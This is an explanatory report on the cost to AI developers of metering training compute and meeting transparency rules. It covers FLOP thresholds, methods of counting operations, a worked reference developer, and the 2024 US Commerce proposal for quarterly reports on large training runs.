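# The cost to AI developers of metering compute and meeting transparency requirements

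## What metering and overhead mean, and how to compute the cost

Metering compute means recording how much computing work an AI developer does, on which chips and for what purpose. Transparency requirements oblige developers to tell a government or the public about that work or about the safety of the resulting models. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have adopted such requirements, and researchers have proposed stricter ones, including mathematical proof of what a company's chips were doing. Each takes staff time, money or the use of the developer's chips, and the overhead is whatever the developer would not have spent anyway. People usually quote overhead as a percentage, which is easy to misread because the same sum can be 1% of one total and less than 0.1% of another.

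### Compute, and why laws refer to it

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model and, more loosely, the chips that do the work. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed rather than the amount of work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, a common legal threshold, in a week would take more than half a million A100s, and in practice rather more, since chips rarely run at full speed.

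During a training run, a model processes a very large body of data while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments that never become products. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry's chips and spending, therefore reserves "final training run" for the run that produced the released version, excluding earlier trial runs. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the largest scale. Some laws define the category by a number of FLOP.

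The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the figure. The largest models now far exceed both thresholds. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, put the highest estimate in December 2026 at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models.

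Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though the worry is about what a model can do. More training compute tends to go with greater capability, and so with greater potential for harm. Compute is cheap to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. It is also hard to dodge, because a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. And it rises with spending, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and that it gets cruder as better algorithms get more capability from each operation. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to choose safety measures on other grounds. If they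 are right that counting is cheap, most of the cost of a compute threshold comes from the duties that apply once a model crosses it.

### Metering, reporting and verification

Discussions of "compute monitoring" often conflate three activities with very different costs. Metering is recording compute use. A developer's cluster software might log that 20,000 chips worked on a certain job for eleven days. Reporting is passing on some of what the log contains, perhaps as a single annual number sent to a regulator. Verification gives the regulator grounds to believe the number without relying on the developer's word. Similarly, a household electricity meter records use, the householder sends in a reading, and an inspector occasionally checks the meter's seal.

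A developer can do metering, reporting or verification badly while doing the others well. For example, it can meter every chip but report nothing, or report a figure based on rough estimates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would allow estimates where exact information is impractical to get, such as when a developer buys answers from another company's model and can't know how many operations went into them. In return, it would require an itemised report that describes each activity, shows how its cost and compute were calculated, and justifies every estimate and exemption. Preparing that report takes engineers' and accountants' time but no resources from the training run. Verification can add as little overhead if an outsider only compares the report with a cloud provider's invoices. It adds much more if the outsider needs new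 hardware in the data centre or needs the developer to repeat part of the computation.

Some transparency requirements involve no metering. For example, once a law requires a developer to publish its safety policy, the cost of complying doesn't depend on how many operations the developer performed.

### The cost formula

One formula covers all of these duties, although most of its terms are zero for any particular one:

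> **Added cost** = (staff hours × hourly wage) + outside fees + (equipment price ÷ years of use) + value of compute diverted or slowed + (days of delay × cost of a day) − what the developer would have spent anyway
>
> **Overhead** = added cost ÷ a stated total

Staff cost is the number of hours worked times an hourly rate, which should include wages, benefits, office space and the other costs of employing someone. At an assumed $150 an hour, a full-time employee working 2,000 hours a year costs $300,000. Engineers at frontier companies can cost far more, and an hour that a senior researcher spends on a form may cost the company more than that hour's salary.

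*Outside fees* go to lawyers, auditors and testing firms.

The annual cost of equipment is its price divided by the number of years it is used, plus upkeep. If a developer buys $30 million of monitoring hardware and uses it for five years, the hardware costs $6 million a year before upkeep. Counting the full price in the first year would overstate that year's hardware cost fivefold.

*Compute diverted or slowed.* Some checks take chips away from other work, and others slow the chips down. It is difficult to choose a price for the lost compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour of one Nvidia H800, a chip common in China. At those rates, 1,000 chips out of service for a year cost $13 million to $26 million. A company short of capacity would have to replace them at the going rate, which may be higher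 than the average rate it pays. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a securities filing, the company said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

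If the company can't find replacements at any price, it loses whatever the chips would have earned. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated from the same company's prospectus that it took in a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is an average over all its compute, including research, so it is only a rough guide to what one more chip would bring in. Still, for a company that is turning customers away, an estimate based on the long-term contract price could be half the actual loss.

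*The cost of delay* is the number of days of delay times the cost per day. A developer that releases late can lose sales and its lead over competitors, and estimates of the cost per day vary widely. If a check makes a training run last a day longer, the chip rent for that day belongs under compute. To avoid counting it twice, the delay term should include only the other losses from releasing late.

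The formula leaves out at least one cost, the potential damage from leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing reports with regulators creates a security risk because the reports may contain sensitive information. In principle, one could add the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would cause, but both numbers would be guesses.

### What the developer would have done anyway

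The last step in the formula, subtracting the baseline (what the developer would spend without the law), matters as much as the earlier terms. Suppose a law requires safety testing that costs $5 million a year, and the developer already spends $4 million on the same tests because its customers expect them. The law adds $1 million, but an estimate that ignores the baseline would report $5 million. A critic and a defender of the law could therefore cite figures that differ by a factor of five, and both could be correct, because one is the total cost of the testing and the other is the cost the law adds.

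The baseline for metering is probably large. Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which kind of chip across several cloud providers, and Forlini quotes the company's statement that it took "years of significant investment to build". That software almost certainly needs a record of which chips are busy and what they are running. Anthropic also has rental bills to check. Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, so the companies that rent it to them have their own records of what was rented.

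Nobody can observe the baseline once the law is in force, though, and it can change. A developer that tests its models voluntarily today might stop when money is tighter, and only then would a law requiring the tests add to its costs. When laws overlap, the baseline also depends on the order in which the analyst counts them. If one state requires a safety document that costs $2 million to write, and a second state accepts the same document after $100,000 of edits, whichever law is counted second appears to add almost no cost. Adding up separate estimates, each made as though no other law existed, gives a total of about $4 million for work that costs $2.1 million.

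### The reference developer

To compare very different duties, this report applies them all to the same hypothetical company, called the reference developer. It spends $10 billion a year on compute, including $1 billion on one 90-day training run.

The reference developer is modest for a frontier developer in late 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), an annual rate of close to $40 billion, or four times the reference developer's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. With growth this fast, the reference developer's spending looks similar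 to Anthropic's about a year earlier.

Its training run, however, is large. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, and as of July 2026 that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An older Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Denain and Wu's method for converting operations into dollars can also convert dollars into operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 230,000 chips for 90 days. If those chips are H800s running at a quarter of their top speed, they perform about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The full range of prices and speeds that Denain and Wu consider for this kind of training gives totals from about 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The run therefore exceeds every threshold mentioned above but falls somewhat short of the estimate for GPT-6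 Astra. Newer chips would perform more operations per dollar.

The run's size relative to the rest of the budget is also plausible, if a little high. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. With the same split, the reference developer would have $5 billion for research and development, and its one big run would take 20% of that. Denain and Wu found shares of 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies.

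The 90-day run length is a round number. Runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. If a run took longer at the same total cost, each day would cost less, but slowing the run by a given percentage would cost the same.

### A 1% slowdown and one employee

Suppose a monitoring requirement makes every chip in the $1 billion run work 1% more slowly. The run costs about $11.1 million a day. To complete the same training, the developer can either keep the chips for about 0.9 days longer or add about 1% more chips at the start and finish on time. Either option costs about $10 million, but the first also delays completion by about 0.9 days, with whatever commercial loss that causes.

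A different requirement might leave the chips alone but oblige the developer to employ one more person full time, at the $300,000 assumed above. The training run costs that much every 39 minutes. The 1% slowdown costs as much as employing 33 such people for a year, and a slowdown of only 0.03% would cost as much as employing one. For a company of this size, the main question about a proposed duty is therefore whether it interferes with chips while they are working. A duty that doesn't interfere with them could require a lot of paperwork and still cost far less.

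### A percentage of what?

The $10 million is 1% of the cost of the training run and 0.1% of what the reference developer spends on compute in a year. Anthropic took in about $1.82 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the reference developer would take in about $18 billion a year, and the $10 million would be about 0.055% of its revenue.

| Added cost | Share of the $1 billion run | Share of $10 billion annual compute | Share of about $18 billion revenue |
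|---|---|---|---|
| One compliance employee, $300,000 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 1% slowdown of the training run, $10 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1% slowdown of all compute for a year, $100 million | 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

"One per cent overhead" can therefore mean $10 million or $100 million, depending on whether the duty covers the final run or every chip the company uses. A published estimate can look alarming or trivial simply because of which total it uses.

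The right total depends on the purpose. The training run suits a duty that applies only to that run, but the figure for the run may be too narrow. Casper and colleagues mention the widely quoted $6 million budget of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training another DeepSeek model whose output helped to train it. Annual compute is the better total for anything that covers the whole fleet. It still omits salaries, and the older Epoch AI study put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. By that measure, a cost equal to 1% of a run's compute is 0.5% to 0.7% of what the model cost to develop.

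Revenue is the best measure of whether a company can afford the duty, but it can change quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026, so a duty with a constant cost would have shrunk by a factor of twelve as a share of revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue over the summer at an annual rate of more than $40 billion, triple the figure of a year before. Profit is an even worse total to divide by, because a percentage of a loss has no useful meaning, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the next.

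Denain and Wu warn that their figures are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run that accounts for 10% of research spending may well perform more than 10% of the operations. A requirement whose cost rises with each operation would then cost more for the final run than its share of spending suggests.

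### Costs that recur and costs that grow

A developer pays some costs once, such as building a reporting system or drafting its first safety policy, and others every year. If set-up costs $2 million and upkeep costs $500,000 a year, the first year costs $2.5 million and the average over five years is $900,000 a year. An estimate can use either figure if it states the period. Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators revise thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for instance every quarter or every six months, because AI technology changes quickly. Each revision could require developers to repeat part of the set-up, so some one-time costs may recur.

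The distinction between fixed costs and costs that grow with compute matters more. Writing a safety policy costs about the same for a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute as for one that spends $40 billion. A 1% slowdown of all chips costs the first company $100 million a year and the second $400 million. While Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, a fixed cost's share of that spending falls to a quarter of what it was the year before, and a proportional cost keeps the same share but quadruples in dollars.

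A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. A $5 million cost would be 3.5% of that, compared with 0.05% of the reference developer's annual compute spending. Compute thresholds reduce this problem by exempting companies that train smaller models, which is one reason Heim and Koessler favor them. They add that this protection weakens over time if a threshold isn't raised, because compute keeps getting cheaper and less wealthy developers can then reach it.

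## Counting the computing operations a developer uses

A developer can count the operations in a training run from the size of the model and its training data, from the hours the chips spent on it, or from counters built into the chips. A large developer normally already has the information for all three methods, and the arithmetic takes minutes. Most of the work is deciding which operations to include in the total, because a modern model depends on synthetic data, other models and many experiments as well as its own training run.

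### From the model and its data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its parameters. This is the forward pass, which produces a prediction. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

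> **Training compute** ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) accepts this formula for many language models. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts.

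For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the formula should include only those active parameters. The formula also leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

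### From chip-hours

The other standard method starts from the hardware:

> **Training compute** = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

Meta trained the same Llama model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. If the run lasted 75 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 16,384 × 6.48 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 11% above the result of the simple parameter formula and 3% above the detailed count.

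The close match depends on those two assumptions. Someone who knew only that such runs usually take two to four months, at 20% to 60% utilisation, could estimate anything from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Meta could look up the actual duration and utilisation in its logs. Every estimate in that range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a very rough estimate is enough to determine this model's legal status. For 23 models with enough published detail to try both methods, Erben and colleagues report that the results typically differ by a factor of 1.4.

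Agreement between the two methods doesn't always show that the estimates are right, though. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' top speed. If a developer puts that figure into the chip-hours formula, the hours and speeds cancel out and leave 6 × parameters × tokens, so any mistake about the operations per token appears in both estimates. Erben and colleagues want regulators to require both estimates so that a mismatch can reveal a false or careless report. This only works if the utilisation figure doesn't come from the model formula.

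### From counters on the chips

Counters on the chips provide such a figure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), describes a method the company uses across large groups of its own chips. Nvidia's AI chips contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Matrix multiplication accounts for about 99.8% of the operations in a standard language-model layer, so measuring the tensor cores captures almost all of the layer's operations.

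One counter gives tensor-pipe activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. A chip's clock also slows down and speeds up with heat and power, and fewer cycles per second means fewer operations. The method therefore combines two readings:

> **Utilisation** ≈ tensor-pipe activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If an H100's tensor cores are active for 40% of cycles, and the clock runs at 1,500 megahertz out of a maximum of 1,830, utilisation is about 33%. At that utilisation, the chip performs about 324 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that rate by the number of chips and the seconds of use gives the total operations.

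The method requires no details of the model and no changes to the training code. This was useful even inside Nvidia, where a review of several large clusters found that only about 20% of the work included software that reported its utilisation.

To test accuracy, Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size on two generations of chip. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and the number format. On the H100, most of the error came from padding. The chip multiplies matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills incomplete blocks with zeros, so it performs extra operations. With a correction for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every configuration were within 2 points.

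The results were less accurate for real training jobs. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the utilisation figures from the counters and the training software differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53 out of a possible 1. Average utilisation was about 25%, so a 6.2-point gap is about a quarter of the operations. For jobs on 768 chips or more, which are closer to a frontier run, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or roughly 2% to 12% of the operations.

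The training software caused some of the worst disagreements. For one 288-chip job, it reported 54% utilisation while the counters showed 26%. Its formula assumed that part of the model was four times as wide as it really was, so a developer that used it for a legal report would have declared about three times the correct number of operations. Correcting the formula lowered the reported utilisation to 18%, which was still below the counters' 26%. When Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs with miscounted operations, the correlation rose to 0.78.

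The counters show the same tensor-pipe activity whether the chip is multiplying 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but an H100 performs twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format. This matters more for legal reporting than for finding idle chips, which is Nvidia's purpose for the counters. To convert utilisation into FLOP, the developer has to know which format each part of the run used, and a wrong guess doubles or halves the answer. The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever its format, so a developer that mixes formats, as many now do, still needs records from its training software.

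### What collecting the counters costs

Pedersen and colleagues say the counters add no runtime overhead, but they didn't test this. The claim is plausible, because the chip updates the counters whether or not anyone reads them, and in the test on 608 jobs the monitoring software collected readings only every 30 seconds. With two readings per chip every 30 seconds, the reference developer's 230,000 chips would produce about 120 billion readings over the 90-day run. At 16 bytes each, they would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive. If collecting them slowed the run by 0.01%, the slowdown would cost $100,000.

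Software that intercepts what programs do can cost much more than counting their operations. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a security system that watches AI agents' file access, network connections and commands on scientific computing clusters. In controlled experiments, the system added 0.33% overhead to compute-heavy jobs and 3.87% to jobs that mostly read and write data. On the $1 billion run, that would be $3.3 million and $38.7 million. Li and colleagues present the percentages as scaling trends, not as measurements of a working deployment. Counting FLOP doesn't involve intercepting file access, so the percentages are more relevant to a regulator who wants a log of everything a training job opened or sent.

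### Records that already exist

A cloud company's invoice already contains much of the information needed for the chip-hours formula. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies record, based on the companies' privacy policies and conversations with people in the industry. For billing, the companies record which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. For maintenance, they also record power use and network traffic, and some record the utilisation of individual chips. They normally can't see the customer's code or data.

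For a developer that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the invoice lists the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' top speed. An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation could still calculate a ceiling on the number of operations by assuming 100%. For the reference developer's run, the ceiling is about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips perform at 25% utilisation.

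Developers keep similar records for inference. Those that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, so they count the tokens in each request. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day therefore uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 7 × 10^25 a year. These figures are approximate, partly because developers sometimes store and reuse earlier results instead of recomputing them.

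Under the main thresholds, these inference records currently have little legal use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold and the revoked US one apply only to training compute. Ansari argues that this leaves a gap, because a developer can sometimes get more capability from a model without further training by letting it work longer on each question. Closing the gap would probably add little metering cost, since the token counts already exist, but someone would have to decide what total to report and over what period.

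A legal duty mainly adds the work of connecting these records to a particular model. Invoices and cluster logs are organised by customer, machine and job, so the developer has to label the jobs that contributed to each model, perhaps over many months and several cloud companies, and keep the labels after the people who ran the jobs have moved on. The European Commission also expects it to document its method, assumptions and the uncertainty in its estimate. Some of this work has to happen early, because EU law requires notification within two weeks of the developer knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the main run begins.

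The work of counting operations depends heavily on the level of detail required. According to Erben and colleagues, hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, the reference developer would have about 10,000 failures during its 90-day run, and would have to account for each one if it reported on every chip. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting the average number of chips, average utilisation and total running time instead. Failures barely affect the total. In the Llama run, they reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

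### Deciding what counts

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of text) made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. How developers counted the rest could hardly change the total. Developers now use much more compute for other steps. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning.

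To decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exclusions. Casper and colleagues would count more. The first of their seven principles covers all the compute the developer used on the project before the final system was ready. The table applies both approaches to an invented model.

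| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula | 8 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Recomputation to save memory | 2.7 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | 2 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted |
| Discarded experiments | 4 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted |
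| **Total** | | **9 × 10^24** | **3.6 × 10^25** |

The same project is just below the EU threshold on one set of rules and more than three times above it on the other.

*Recomputation.* The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes up memory, so developers often throw them away and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight, so a run with 10^25 declared FLOP executes about 1.33 × 10^25. Pedersen and colleagues found this in a 256-chip job, where the software calculated 26% utilisation and the counters measured 34%. Adding recomputation to the software's formula raised its figure to 33%.

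Casper and colleagues want to count recomputation because the chips perform those operations, and because they expect developers to exploit narrow definitions. But recomputation doesn't make a model more capable. If it counted, two developers could train identical models and report different totals because one had less memory. The Commission excludes recomputation, which seems better suited to a threshold that stands in for capability. Under that rule, though, a developer working from chip counters must estimate the recomputation and subtract it, or report too high a total.

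*Synthetic data.* Developers often train a model on text written by another model or by an earlier version of the same one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including outputs the developer rejected, unless the data is publicly available. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This adds to the record-keeping, because an engineering team has little other reason to track answers it discarded. Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data, arguing that a developer could buy the same data elsewhere and report nothing. They acknowledged, however, that the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

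*Distillation.* A developer can train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, although a draft of its guidelines had included it. Casper and colleagues regard this omission as the most serious loophole, because a student trained with little compute can inherit much of the ability of a teacher that needed far more. It is hard to close. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to measure how much of a student's capability comes from the compute spent on an auxiliary model. If one teacher trains five students, regulators also have to decide whether to count the teacher's full compute five times. Counting it in full each time would at least be easy to administer when the developer owns the teacher, because the developer already has the total.

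*Discarded experiments.* The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what researchers learned from them. Casper and colleagues oppose leaving out discarded branches of a project, though they accept that it is unclear whether general research should count. Counting experiments could create more paperwork than any other choice about what to count. The reference developer's staff would have to assign $4 billion a year of research compute outside the main run to particular models, even though many experiments inform several models or none.

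Disagreements also arise when a developer combines existing models. Suppose it merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's rule, the compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest single contribution, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that developers could abuse this by spreading compute over many models of similar size.

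Casper and colleagues propose leaving two things out of the count. The first is existing resources that anyone can get for free, although a regulator might still count those that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count. The second is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage safety work. The Commission excludes tests of a model but counts any training that changes the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. Erben and colleagues agree that safety training should count, because it can also make a model more capable. Exempting work by purpose would also cost more to administer, because the developer would have to justify each claim to an auditor.

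Another of the seven principles calls for separate thresholds for compute and for money. Text written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, while text written by machines is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between them. A second threshold requires a second set of accounts, though the company's finance department has most of the figures. The remaining principles, on estimates, itemised reports and regular updates, apply whatever definition a regulator chooses.

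### How precise the count must be

The Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The reference developer's main run is 45 times the EU threshold, so a 30% error could not change its status. For the invented model in the table, the allowed error gives a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. Careful counting therefore matters most for mid-sized models, and a frontier developer may release several of those each year.

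The margin also lets developers avoid measuring very small items precisely. In an example from Erben and colleagues, one method of adjusting a finished model to people's preferences used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. They suggest exempting from detailed tracking any technique that adds less than 20%, unless regulators have a particular reason to want the information. An exemption of this kind would save a lot of labour with almost no loss of accuracy, although several exempt techniques could together add more than 20%.

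A rough budget for the reference developer might allow 1,000 hours to set up the labels and reporting software, plus 100 hours for each of ten models a year. The first year would then take 2,000 hours, about one full-time employee's work, and cost $300,000 at $150 an hour. If a stricter, itemised system took 400 hours per model, the total would be 5,000 hours and $750,000. These hours are assumptions, but the actual hours would have to be more than ten times as high before they cost as much as a 1% slowdown in the main run.

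### What a self-reported count cannot show

The developer controls the software that reads its chip counters, so it can change the readings, replace them with readings from another job, or leave out some of the chips. Pedersen and colleagues designed their method for a company that wants to know how well its own chips are working and has no reason to falsify the readings, but a developer reporting to a regulator may have a reason to do so.

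Billing records are better evidence in this respect, because Heim and colleagues judge them very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. But some developers own their data centres and so keep the records themselves. An invoice also shows only how long the customer had the chips, so a developer could describe part of a training run as inference, or assign it to a different model, without changing the number of hours. Unusually strong performance for the declared compute might reveal this, but a better training method could also explain it.

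Stronger evidence would have to come from tamper-resistant meters or from proofs that the declared computation took place. Even a proven count would cover only the runs that the developer declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose keeping and checking a register of what all the chips in a data centre were doing, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a hidden training run. The reference developer's main run uses a tenth of the 5 billion chip-hours that the company buys in a year at $2 each, which leaves enough for nine more runs of the same size.

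## The US proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report their large training runs and computing clusters every quarter. The number of operations would have determined who had to report, but the reports would also have covered security, test results and future plans, all of which take more staff time than counting operations. The rule never took effect, but it is a useful case because the government published an estimate of the hours compliance would take, which industry groups disputed.

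### Who had to report, and when

The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys industries important to national defence. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) would have applied to any US person or company that did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
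- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s, each running at its top speed for 16-bit numbers, to reach the threshold for clusters. The reference developer's 230,000 chips would have more than twice the threshold speed if they formed a single cluster. The developer's main run would also exceed the training threshold. The draft doesn't make clear whether a developer that rents a cluster has come into possession of it.

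Companies would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October to identify their activities and plans. BIS would then have sent questions on four topics: the training work and its security; who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected them; the results of red-team tests for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response; and anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. BIS could have added others, so a developer couldn't have known beforehand how much it would have to write.

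The company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct them. It had 7 days to answer any request for clarification, although it could ask for more time. Those periods add up to 51 days, more than half a quarter, not counting the time BIS needed to read the answers. BIS could also return an incomplete answer more than once, so a busy developer might finish one round shortly before the next notice was due. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

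The draft did not require developers to wait for BIS before training or releasing a model, and it imposed no requirements on the chips. The compute and delay terms in the cost formula are therefore zero, which leaves staff time, outside fees and the risk of a leak.

### What became of the proposal

BIS based the rule on Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order with the 10^26 threshold, and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS appears neither to have issued a final rule nor to have formally withdrawn the draft. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the regulatory actions agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, doesn't mention the rule, though such a list might omit abandoned proposals.

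BIS kept its legal power to run surveys after the order ended. It had planned to collect the AI reports under a clearance that it uses for surveys of many industries. It applied to extend that clearance in August 2025, and its notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025), cited the Defense Production Act and two older executive orders as its authority. A later administration could probably revive the AI reports under the same authority.

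### The estimate of 5,000 hours

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate the "burden hours" that a request for information will take. An agency normally multiplies the number of respondents by the responses each gives a year and the hours per response. For the AI rule, BIS published only the product, 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents". Elsewhere in the notice, it said that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

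Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year is 333 hours per company. At $150 an hour, that costs each company $50,000, which is 0.0005% of the reference developer's annual compute spending, or the cost of six and a half minutes of its main training run.

The figure of 333 hours per company is a minimum average, because it divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the highest number BIS expected. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mistakenly called it the maximum. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each. The word "new" also makes it unclear whether the 5,000 hours include companies that had already answered an earlier BIS survey, which would have had to report only changes since then. But even if a single company did all 5,000 hours of work, it would cost $750,000, or 0.0075% of the reference developer's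 compute spending.

Spread over four reports, 333 hours is 83 hours a quarter, or about two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber's letter lists five teams that would have to contribute: the people who run the computing infrastructure, those who build the models, those who test them, business staff who forecast customers' demand for compute, and lawyers. If they split the time equally, each team would have less than 17 hours to gather its information, write it up, have it checked and answer BIS's further questions. That seems too little for a first report, though it is more believable for later ones, which would mostly update the first.

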